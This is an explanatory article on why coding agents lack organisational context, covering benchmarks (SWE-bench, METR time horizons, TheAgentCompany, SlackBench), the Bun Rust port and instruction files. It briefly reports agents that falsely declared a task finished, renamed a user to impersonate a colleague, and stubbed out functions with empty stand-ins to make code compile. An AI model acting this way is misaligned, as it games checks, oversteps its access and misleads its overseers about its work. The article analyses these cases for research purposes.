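# How organisational context shapes what coding agents can safely do: documentation, conventions and human answers

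## What a coding agent does not know about the organisation it works in

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and uses other tools over many steps to finish a software task. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent searches the code, edits it, runs the tests and reports the result.

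Much programming work changes software that a company already runs, and that software reflects years of decisions, such as which customers get which price. Like a skilled programmer on the first day of a new job, a coding agent does not know what was decided or why one odd-looking line has to stay. How much work the company can safely leave to the agent depends a good deal on how it learns these things.

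### How a coding agent works

The language model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, the harness, gives it tools, loads text for it and runs the commands it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), from OpenAI, describes the cycle. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

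Codex's first prompt contains general instructions for the model, descriptions of the tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for approval, any instructions from the user or the project, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. It contains nothing about the company unless somebody put it there. Each later request includes the whole conversation, because the server does not rely on a stored copy, so apart from its training the model has only the text in the request.

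The context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, limits how much information about its organisation a coding agent can use at once. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. Windows have grown, and Anthropic lists several models that take one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough for several hundred thousand words of English. But a larger window helps only with text that someone has written and that the agent or the harness has found.

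Every new session starts with a fresh context window, but some information carries over. The harness loads instruction files, which hold standing guidance and usually sit with the code. Claude Code also keeps notes that the agent writes for itself from a developer's corrections. Anthropic limits the part of those notes that loads at the start of a session to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The agent's memory is therefore short, and it begins with what has already gone wrong on that project.

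Tools have to supply the rest. Claude Code can run any command its user could run, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, can give it access to a ticket system or a chat archive. But the agent still has to search these sources to learn what they contain, and it needs some sign that there is anything to search for.

### Organisational context and practical autonomy

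Organisational context is what a worker must know about a particular organisation to do a task properly there: its rules, past decisions, systems, people and limits of authority. A model's training covers very little of it. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, a paper from Yahoo, contrasts companies with open-source projects. An open-source repository (the store of a project's code and its history) tends to contain its own contribution rules, and models have learned open-source conventions by training on so much of this code. A company's naming rules, deployment limits and compliance duties are private, so models can't learn them from more training on public text. According to Bakal, an agent's first attempt usually breaks a rule it had no way of knowing, a developer corrects it, the next attempt breaks another rule, and the failed attempts and corrections accumulate in the context window.

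Bakal, whose paper proposes a format for packaging such knowledge, concludes that the bottleneck is the organisation of knowledge and not the capability of models. This goes too far as a general claim, because a stronger model can infer more from the same code and is more likely to notice inconsistencies. But no model can infer an arbitrary decision that left no trace in anything it can read, and companies have many such decisions.

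This is why a test score is a poor guide to how much work a company can leave to an agent unsupervised. Benchmark capability is the share of prepared, automatically graded tasks that an agent solves. Practical autonomy is the range of work an agent can do in a given organisation without supervision and at acceptable risk. A benchmark score depends on the model and its harness, so it stays the same from one company to the next, whereas practical autonomy also depends on the organisation. It can rise without a change of model when a team writes down its release procedure or sets up a test database with no real customer data, and it can fall when the only engineer who understands the billing system resigns.

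Managers already judge human newcomers in roughly this way. Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 engineering managers at Microsoft for *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, and ten treated independence as the final checkpoint for a new team member. The signs they looked for included answering customers' questions and leading work on complex features, which a programming test would barely measure.

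### Where the knowledge lies

What an agent lacks can sit in four places: the code itself, written documents and rules, records of discussion, and people's heads.

Source code shows what a program does, but a reader often cannot tell from it whether anyone meant the program to do that. *Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) surveyed developers at Microsoft, two thirds of whom called understanding the rationale behind code a serious problem. They reported spending on average 42% of their code-understanding time reading the source, 20% in a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it) and 16% on the notes and differences from earlier changes. An agent can do all of this. *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape* (Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues, 2010) reported on 18 newcomers to projects at IBM. One of them was working on a bug report when a colleague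 explained that the bug was intentional, because the team had built the feature that way to comply with a standard. An agent with the same bug report and no colleague to explain this might well have fixed the bug and made the feature non-compliant.

Documents should fill that gap. The software consultancy Thoughtworks uses the term "codified context" for material such as instruction files and architecture decision records (short notes on a design choice and the reasons for it), which teams often keep under version control with a clear owner. Ordinary design documents have been less well maintained. The developers whom LaToza and colleagues interviewed said that authors write them to clarify their ideas and that almost nobody updates them. Respondents to the follow-up survey estimated that 51% of the documents within their teams were up to date, and the researchers could not explain why this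 was higher than the interviews suggested.

The reasons for a decision often turn up in discussions. Thoughtworks groups meeting notes and chat messages as "ambient context", which has no clear owner and usually concerns a specific situation. Bug trackers also hold some of these reasons. At IBM, newcomers read closed bug reports next to the matching code changes to work out why a piece of code existed. This worked where teams had linked the two and written proper descriptions, but not where the entry was just "Bug Fixed".

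*Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (Ko, DeLine and Venolia, 2007) reports observations of seventeen Microsoft developers at work. Coworkers were their most frequent source of information, and in most cases knowledge about design existed only in coworkers' minds. When the right person was away, the task often had to wait. LaToza and colleagues found that almost every team had a "team historian", the person to go to with questions about the code. They also found that developers who got an answer from a colleague in person rarely wrote it down, because adding even a comment to the code meant going through the whole routine for submitting a change, and some feared that having their name on the comment would make them the expert.

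These studies observed people at two large companies, well before coding agents existed. Since then, chat tools have probably moved some of those corridor conversations into searchable text. The text helps an agent only if it has access to the chat and can tell a decision from a passing remark.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that people know more than they can tell. Tacit knowledge is the usual name for what people use in their work but have not written down and may find hard to state. Bakal counts much of what makes a company's developers effective as tacit knowledge. It includes facts that are easy to state when someone asks, such as a price limit that a manager remembers but has not written down, as well as judgement that may be impossible to put into words, such as a sense of which changes suit a system and which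 will spoil it.

The computer scientist Peter Naur gave the strong version of this idea for software in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He held that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person who has a theory of something can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of it corresponds to, why each piece is as it is, and how best to fit in a new demand.

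Naur's main case is a good compiler written by group A. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and received the full annotated program text, lengthy written design discussions and personal advice from group A. In several major instances, group B proposed additions that bypassed facilities already in the compiler, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. Members of group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the many patches added to it had made it useless.

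Naur concluded that rebuilding the theory of a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and that a newcomer has to work alongside people who already have the theory. He reasoned that to change a program well, a programmer must see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that rules cannot capture this kind of resemblance, just as they cannot capture the resemblance between two faces.

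The compiler case shows that good documentation was not enough for Group B, a capable team, but it does not show that documentation can never be enough. The argument from similarity is also weaker now that software recognises faces without anyone having stated the rules. A model might pick up some of a program's theory in the same way, from the code and its history. Naur's warning still applies to the common hope that an agent will make changes that fit simply because it has loaded every document.

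Research on newcomers supports this. When Dagenais and colleagues asked the IBM newcomers what had helped most, half named being able to build and run the product, because they could then change things and see what happened. Mentors, code examples and frequent feedback also helped. At Microsoft, Ju and colleagues found that new team members looked in the documentation before they asked anyone, and that 41 of the 61 tasks these newcomers described had taught them something. *Towards the First Code Contribution* (2024), which drew on a survey of about 100 practitioners, found that the information a newcomer needs varies with the person and the project, so no standard package would serve everyone.

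An agent can do much of what a newcomer does to learn, such as reading the documents, running the product and taking corrections. But the newcomer at IBM who visited a colleague's office also noticed which books were on the shelf and asked about them, and others who talked in person learned useful things they had not asked about. They remembered what they learned for the next task. An agent mostly gets what it searches for and keeps what a person or part of the harness has saved.

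### An invented example: two discounts at one checkout

Suppose an online shop lets customers use either a coupon or a loyalty discount, and a developer asks a coding agent to let them combine the two. The programming is easy, but the agent lacks five pieces of knowledge about the organisation.

| | What the agent lacks | Where the answer lies | What may happen if it carries on regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
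| (a) | The fast test command | In the code, in one script among dozens | Each test run takes forty minutes instead of one |
| (b) | The team's rule for handling money: store whole cents and round once, at the end | In reviewers' habits and in the newer code | Totals come out a cent wrong, or a reviewer rejects the change |
| (c) | The order of the discounts: coupon first, then loyalty | In an old chat thread | Customers pay the wrong price |
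| (d) | The maximum combined discount: 25% | In the pricing manager's head | The shop sells too cheaply |
| (e) | Whether a credential (here, a database password) in a configuration file reaches live customer data | With the people who run the database | A test alters or exposes real customers' records |

The order matters because one discount is a fixed sum and the other is a percentage. On an €80 basket, a €10 coupon followed by a 10% loyalty discount gives €63, while the reverse order gives €62. The existing tests cover one discount at a time, so they pass with either order. On a €40 basket, the agreed order gives €27, which is 32.5% off. Under the pricing manager's limit, the customer should pay €30.

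One line in an instruction file is enough to give a coding agent the test command. That line applies to nearly every task, and an agent that never sees it only loses time.

The rule for money should also be written down, but that does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Anthropic describes instruction files as context that the model takes into account, not as settings that the software enforces. Older code in the same shop may also break the rule, and an agent that copies the code around it will copy the mistake. The team therefore needs an automatic check or an attentive reviewer as well as the written rule.

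Loading years of chat into every session for one thread about discounts would be wasteful. The agent instead needs a way to search the archive, a reason to suspect that the order was ever disputed, and a way to tell whether the decision still holds.

The agent cannot find the 25% limit by searching, so it has to ask. To do that, it must first realise that a limit might exist, and nothing in the request suggests one. Once the pricing manager has answered, someone can record the figure in a document, where an agent can find it in the next session.

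Testing the credential is dangerous because, if the database is live, the test query itself reaches the customers' records. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can restore files it has edited but cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases. Better documentation would lower the risk, but the dependable remedy is to limit what the agent can do through permissions in the harness and the company's systems. If the shop replaces the credential with one that opens only a test database, the agent can finish the task without knowing which database the old one opened.

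## What benchmark scores leave out

If a benchmark designer turned the discount task into a test item, most of what made it hard would disappear. An automatic grader needs a right answer to check against, so the designer would write the order of the discounts and the 25% limit into the task description. The agent would also work on a test database with no real customers. The task would become a modest programming exercise, and the shop would learn little from a good score about how an agent copes when nobody has written those rules down.

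*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is whatever is hard about a task when the worker already has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to find those things, reconcile them or get them from other people. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, a personnel officer may have to work out, after a merger, the date from which some employees' service counts. The calculation is trivial, but the right answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, and these may disagree.

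### How a SWE-bench task is made

SWE-bench, probably the best-known benchmark for coding agents, uses real bug reports, but the way it was built removes most of the organisational difficulty. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and it changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests on the code with and without the rest of the change. They dropped any candidate that would not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

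The agent gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It has to change the code to fix the problem. The grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some failed before the original fix and passed after it, and the others check that the rest of the software still works. The agent solves the task only if all the tests pass. The repositories average 438,000 lines of code, while the original fixes changed about 33 lines on average, so a large part of the problem is finding the right place to edit. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

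Other people have done much of the work before the agent starts. The project's maintainers have decided that the issue deserved a fix and that they wanted this one. A company's list of open requests also contains duplicates, requests that conflict with next month's plans, and bug reports about behaviour the team wants to keep, like the intentional bug at IBM. The filter removes most such cases. The researchers have prepared an environment in which the software installs, the tests run, and the agent can't reach a live system. The contributor who fixed the problem has defined success by writing tests, already knowing the solution.

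The description is less finished, because in the original benchmark it is whatever a user wrote. In 2024 OpenAI tried to fix this by having software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers to each task, and remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The 500 tasks that remained make up SWE-bench Verified. This was a sensible way to get a cleaner measure of programming ability, but it also removed many of the tasks in which a developer at work would have asked somebody what the request meant.

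### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That month OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

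OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description didn't mention. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are therefore faulty, and an agent that solved every task except these would score about 84%.

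One of the faulty tasks concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name, so an agent that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails. The project's developers chose the name, and the agent had no way to discover it. A reviewer on the project could have supplied it in one comment, but the agent has nobody to ask in the benchmark, and its score doesn't distinguish a gap in its knowledge of the project from a programming error.

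The leaked solutions could instead raise scores. SWE-bench tasks come from public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it took the parameter from Django's release notes, which it had seen in training. Training can't supply such details for a company's private code, so a model may well do better on a famous public project than on an equally difficult private one.

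Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of leaked solutions. Better tests and fewer leaks make benchmarks a more accurate measure of programming, but the scores still leave out the work that people did before the agent started.

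### Experienced developers in their own projects

METR, a non-profit research institute that evaluates AI systems, measured how long real work takes people who know their project very well, with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (recorded changes) to it. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

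The developers listed real issues they wanted to work on, splitting up anything likely to take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools for each issue. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR paid them $150 an hour. They reported their own working times and typically recorded their screens. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models far behind those in use today.

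Issues took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. A later post, METR (2026), gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The estimate is the percentage increase in average time, adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each issue to be. Without that adjustment, the increase was 34%, because the issues where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20%.

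Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- the developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it where it did not help
- they knew their repositories very well
- the repositories were large and complex
- the AI's output was unreliable (they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions)
- the AI lacked what the researchers call "implicit repository context", the undocumented knowledge of the code that developers use when they decide how to change it

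One developer said that AI behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong places. Another described a "weird case of backwards compatibility" that required the team to keep one specific line. The model did not have this information, and the developer found this sort of thing very hard to pass on.

These remarks closely fit the idea of organisational context, but they are the only direct evidence for the fifth explanation. The trial did not vary how much the AI knew about the projects, so nobody can tell how much of the 19% slowdown came from missing context. There is somewhat better evidence that the developers' own familiarity contributed, since AI slowed them down more on the kinds of issues they had often handled before. That may only mean that experts are hard to speed up. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison initially suspected that the developers were still learning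 to use the tools. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that there was probably no single cause.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. This time the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

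METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from them. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The missing developers and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, so METR thinks the real savings were likely larger. It believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

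The second experiment also leaves open whether missing implicit context was the main cause of the first result. If it was, AI should have helped more in the newly recruited projects, some of which were smaller and younger and so had less unwritten history. The estimated benefit was smaller for the new recruits than for the returning developers, but the intervals overlap widely and the selection problems could easily account for the difference.

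The complaint has persisted with newer models. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, a July 2026 study of people who build and use agents for software engineering, participants said that much of the project knowledge their agents needed had never been recorded and that people could get it only by talking to each other. Some teams had set up their agents to pause when such knowledge was missing, so that a developer could find the person who had it.

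### Whose hours a time horizon counts

METR also publishes the most widely quoted measure of how much work a model can do alone, the time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains the method. Each of 228 software tasks has a length, the time a professional software engineer needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes without help half of the time. GPT-4's is estimated at four minutes. Horizons have since grown so much that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the trend, excludes models with horizons above 16 hours. The same paper warns that a time horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended. An agent may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes, and a company may still want someone to watch it.

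How long a task takes depends on who does it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, describes a test on five recent issues from an internal METR repository. The repository's regular maintainers fixed them, and so did contractors of the kind METR uses to time its other tasks. The maintainers then scored the work as they would in an ordinary review. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. METR also gave the issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and the models' results were consistent with their results on the other tasks if the contractors' time is used as the task length.

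So a job that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could count as 1 hour 40 minutes to six hours of human work. Suppose a manager reads that a model has a time horizon of eight hours and gives it a job that takes the company's senior engineer eight hours. By METR's ratios, that job would take a capable outsider between one and nearly four working weeks. The model has an even chance of success on a job that the senior engineer would finish in roughly half an hour to an hour and a half.

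Five issues from one repository are too few to establish a conversion rate between contractors' times and those of long-serving staff, but the direction of the gap is still informative. The gap must be smaller for work that needs little background. An agent starts a session with roughly as much knowledge of the organisation as a contractor has on the first morning, so contractors' times are a fair comparison for it. They are weaker evidence of whether it can replace someone who has been there for years.

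The result is also encouraging. When the contractors did resolve an issue, they could find the knowledge they lacked given enough hours, and an agent reads much faster than a contractor.

### Benchmarks that simulate a workplace

Some researchers have tried to include the organisation in the test. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company with its own code repositories, shared files, project tracker and chat system. Its 175 tasks cover software development, project management, finance, personnel and administration. The agent can message colleagues played by a language model, each with a name, a role and a set of responsibilities. Agents earn points for intermediate steps, such as asking the right person, as well as for the finished work. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours making the tasks.

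The best model in the tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. Agents did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, which many people would call easier but which involved collecting information from colleagues and filling in forms. Some failures were social. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next, was told to talk to Chen Xinyi, and then declared the task finished without contacting her. Another could not find the person it needed in the chat system, so it renamed a different user to match that person's name.

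Models have improved greatly since then, and some workplace benchmarks have little room left for improvement. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) returns to a set of 690 office tasks. GPT-4 completed 43% of them in 2024, and Claude Fable 5 completed 98% in June 2026. GPT-4 caused harmful side effects in 26% of the tasks. The newer models rarely do, but they still make some basic mistakes, which occasionally cause irreversible damage.

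Newer benchmarks are harder because they contain more of an organisation's history. For *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, November 2026), people and coding agents carried out research projects while discussing them in Slack, a workplace chat tool. This produced 15 channels with around 3,000 messages, linked to 14 code repositories and nine shared documents. People wrote about a third of the messages and heavily rewrote another third. The 140 questions cover four kinds of work: finding a fact scattered over several sources, noticing that a question has no answer, summarising someone's contributions, and inferring a situation that nobody states, such as one team member leaving the work to the others.

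| Agent (harness and model) | Finding facts | Noticing unanswerable questions | Summarising | Inferring situations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 90% | 77% | 83% | 80% |
| Muse Code, Muse Wonder | 81% | 63% | 71% | 80% | 74% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 72% | 72% | 83% | 74% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 75% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT 6 Astra | 62% | 54% | 66% | 60% | 60% |

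Most of the 33 combinations of model and harness scored below 66%. The second column matters most for unsupervised work, because an agent that misses a false premise acts on it. When GPT 6.1 Sol was asked whether a problem with a service called OpenRouter had been solved, it began by answering yes. It mentioned only at the end that its answer concerned a different problem, and it never established that the OpenRouter problem did not exist. GPT 6 Astra gave answers of this kind to 25% of the questions in that category, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 8%.

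Li and colleagues also found that the same agents scored about eight percentage points higher on average when they could search the chat history as ordinary files than when they had to use Slack's search tools. This difference comes from how an organisation stores its records and gives agents access to them, not from the model.

SlackBench is also limited, because its projects are academic and its agents can only read and have no colleague to ask. *WorkWorlds* (2026) notes that TheAgentCompany resets its environment for each task and contains only the systems and data that the tasks need. A real company also has a history, most of it irrelevant to the current task, and its employees do not all have access to the same files. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) gives agents in six simulated departments different permissions and makes them delegate to each other, but acknowledges that it omits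 people's preferences, informal communication habits and messy records. *AutoBuddy* (2026) does not assign tasks. Its agent watches one simulated employee's mail, chat, calendar and files and has to work out what needs doing, which SWE-bench specifies in advance.

*MiniCorp* (2026) describes the trade-off behind many of these choices. Benchmarks with realistic documents tend to consist of standalone assignments, while those that cover months of running a business tend to use a small, simplified world. Realism also takes considerable resources. A simulated colleague may answer more readily and clearly than a busy person.

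Barres and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks by six organisational conditions, including how information is spread, who has authority and whether circumstances change during the work. Only 23% of the benchmarks were described as including any of the six. The share is rising, from one in 49 among benchmarks published before 2023 to a third among those from 2026. But benchmarks that include authority usually represent it as a written policy, and almost none include work with colleagues. The classification relies on the papers' descriptions, so the true share could be lower if some benchmarks are less realistic than described.

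### The Bun port: when the old program is the specification

One project seems to show that organisational context hardly matters. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude (a pre-release version of Fable 5) translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that were common in Bun. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the old program had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation took 11 days. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. The work cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

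Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and so has a reason to present the result favourably. But the result is real. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside an ordinary copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, so the new version was already on many computers.

The job was enormous, but there was little of the usual uncertainty about what to build, because Bun was supposed to do exactly what it had done before. An agent unsure how an odd case should work could check the matching Zig file. It only had to reproduce what a strange line did, so it didn't need to know why the line was there. The agents also copied at least one off-by-one error from the old code this way.

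The tests were almost as important. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could run on the new program. On one Linux system, the suite had more than 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The tests defined success for the agents, so no manager had to explain it, and Sumner merged the new code only when all the tests passed on every platform.

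Sumner supplied much of what was left. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents drew up a table showing how long the program needed each piece of data in memory. Two reviewing agents then checked every translated file against the original and these documents. For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output and corrected the instructions. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, the agents began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. He had written the first version of Bun himself, so he had what Naur called the theory of the program, and it was also up to him to decide when the translation was good enough to merge.

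The errors that got through show where this specification had gaps. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things the port broke), all since fixed. In one, the old code calculated the size of a storage block, but an agent used 64 as a temporary value. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Every test passed because none used that many, but real projects then hit the limit. In another, a line looked nearly the same in both languages, but Rust leaves it out of the released version of a program, so the software lost a step it needed.

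Nineteen regressions are few for a change of about a million lines. In Barres and colleagues' terms, the port was technically very hard but organisationally fairly easy, and agents are now extremely good at such work. A company with a thorough test suite, or a working program to copy, can give agents far more work than a time horizon would suggest.

The online shop could port its whole checkout in the same way. The agents would carry over the coupon, the loyalty discount and the rule that customers can use only one of them, without asking anyone. Letting customers combine the two is a much smaller job, but the old program has never done it, so its code and tests contain neither the agreed order nor the 25% limit.

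## Instruction files in the repository

The easiest way to tell a coding agent something about a project is to write it in a text file where the harness will look for it. These instruction files are usually named AGENTS.md, an open format that many coding agents support, or CLAUDE.md, the name that Claude Code uses. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and recently active projects on GitHub. In October 2026, 26.3% of them had at least one such file in their top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 projects with the most stars.

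Agents mostly follow the instructions in these files. Experiments have not shown that this helps them solve more tasks, but the experiments leave out much of what a company would want the files for.

### From a text file to the model's prompt

A developer can write the instruction file by hand or have the agent draft it. In Claude Code, the command `/init` has the agent read through the code and write a CLAUDE.md containing the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. Codex has a similar command. Anthropic advises developers to add what the agent would not find on its own, and to do so when, for example, the agent repeats a mistake or a reviewer catches something the agent should have taken into account. Zarzycki found traces of such a command in 15.8% of the projects that had instructions. The real share is probably higher, because some tools leave no trace.

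The harness finds the file, so the model does not have to look for it. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex first reads a personal file from the developer's settings. It then reads at most one file from each folder on the path from the project's top folder down to the folder where the developer launched it. It joins the files in that order, so the most specific instructions come last, and by default it stops adding files at 32 kibibytes, or about 5,000 words. In OpenAI's example, a shared project's payments folder has its own file with a rule to use `make test-payments` instead of the usual test command. An agent launched in the payments folder gets that rule, but one launched in the top folder does not.

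Claude Code likewise combines the instruction files from its starting folder and every folder above it. It also loads a subfolder's instruction file once it opens something in that subfolder. Since September 2026 it has been able to read AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. Many developers had already added a CLAUDE.md that just pointed to AGENTS.md. In Zarzycki's census, 1,540 of the 2,388 projects with both files did this.

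The harness then puts the text into the prompt, before the developer's request. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) explains why the file carries more weight than the code it describes. The model receives the file as an instruction, and Claude Code adds a preamble telling the model to follow it exactly. The model receives the project's code later, as tool output. Model developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that malicious text in a web page or file can't take over the agent. In Xu and Wu's tests with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, agents followed the file in 90.1% of choices where the existing code contradicted it, which is a problem if the file is out of date.

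Automatic loading also makes the agent much more likely to see the text. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study of open-source projects with written rules on AI contributions. Without a reminder of these rules, agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Claude Code also rereads the top-level CLAUDE.md after summarising a long conversation, so those instructions remain available even though something a developer typed early on may be lost.

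The model may still not follow an instruction, especially one that is vague or conflicts with another. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model does. Automatic checks seem to work better than text alone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also cites ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

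### What developers write in them

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories to which coding agents had contributed. The median length was 485 words for Claude Code files, 336 for Codex files and 535 for GitHub Copilot files. They then read 332 of the files and sorted the instructions into 16 types, several of which could appear in the same file.

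| Type of instruction | Share of files | An example from one project |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | The tests for the web part take about 15 seconds |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% | Write constants in capitals with underscores |
| Architecture | 68.1% | Business logic belongs in the folder `src/core` |
| Development process | 65.1% | Run the formatter and the tests before sharing a change |
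| Build and run | 63.0% | `npm run dev` starts the development server |
| Security | 14.8% | Services are visible only within their own workspace by default |
| Performance | 14.5% | Do not create new objects while drawing the page |

An agent could work out much of this from the code, given time. The reasons behind the rules are harder to infer, and the files seldom include them. In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of instructions had no stated reason, and only about one project in ten cited an incident or other evidence for any of its rules. A language model did the classifying, so these shares are approximate.

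Developers often edit instruction files after creating them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that between 59% and 67% of the files, depending on the agent, had changed after their first version. Edits to Claude Code and Codex files typically came about a day apart. Developers mostly add text. The median edit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, and the median deletion was below 15 words for all three agents. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any. Developers at companies may update their files less often. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers had never edited 73.8% of the AI configuration files after first saving them.

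*Agent READMEs* also contains a small test of whether writing a rule down changes the code. One project that used Claude Code added a four-space indentation rule to its instruction file. The share of relevant lines in the agent's changes that broke the rule then fell from 61% to 11%. The comparison has no control group, and the agent or the developers' habits may also have changed, but a drop that large is hard to explain without the rule.

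### Whether agents solve more tasks

SWE-bench alone can't show whether developers' instruction files help, because its projects don't have any. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) therefore built a second benchmark, CTXBENCH, from less famous Python projects that have them. They looked for projects with an instruction file, a test suite and at least 400 pull requests. They kept 138 of 5,694 pull requests from 12 projects as tasks. Each had to refer to an issue, change Python code and have an effect that a test could check.

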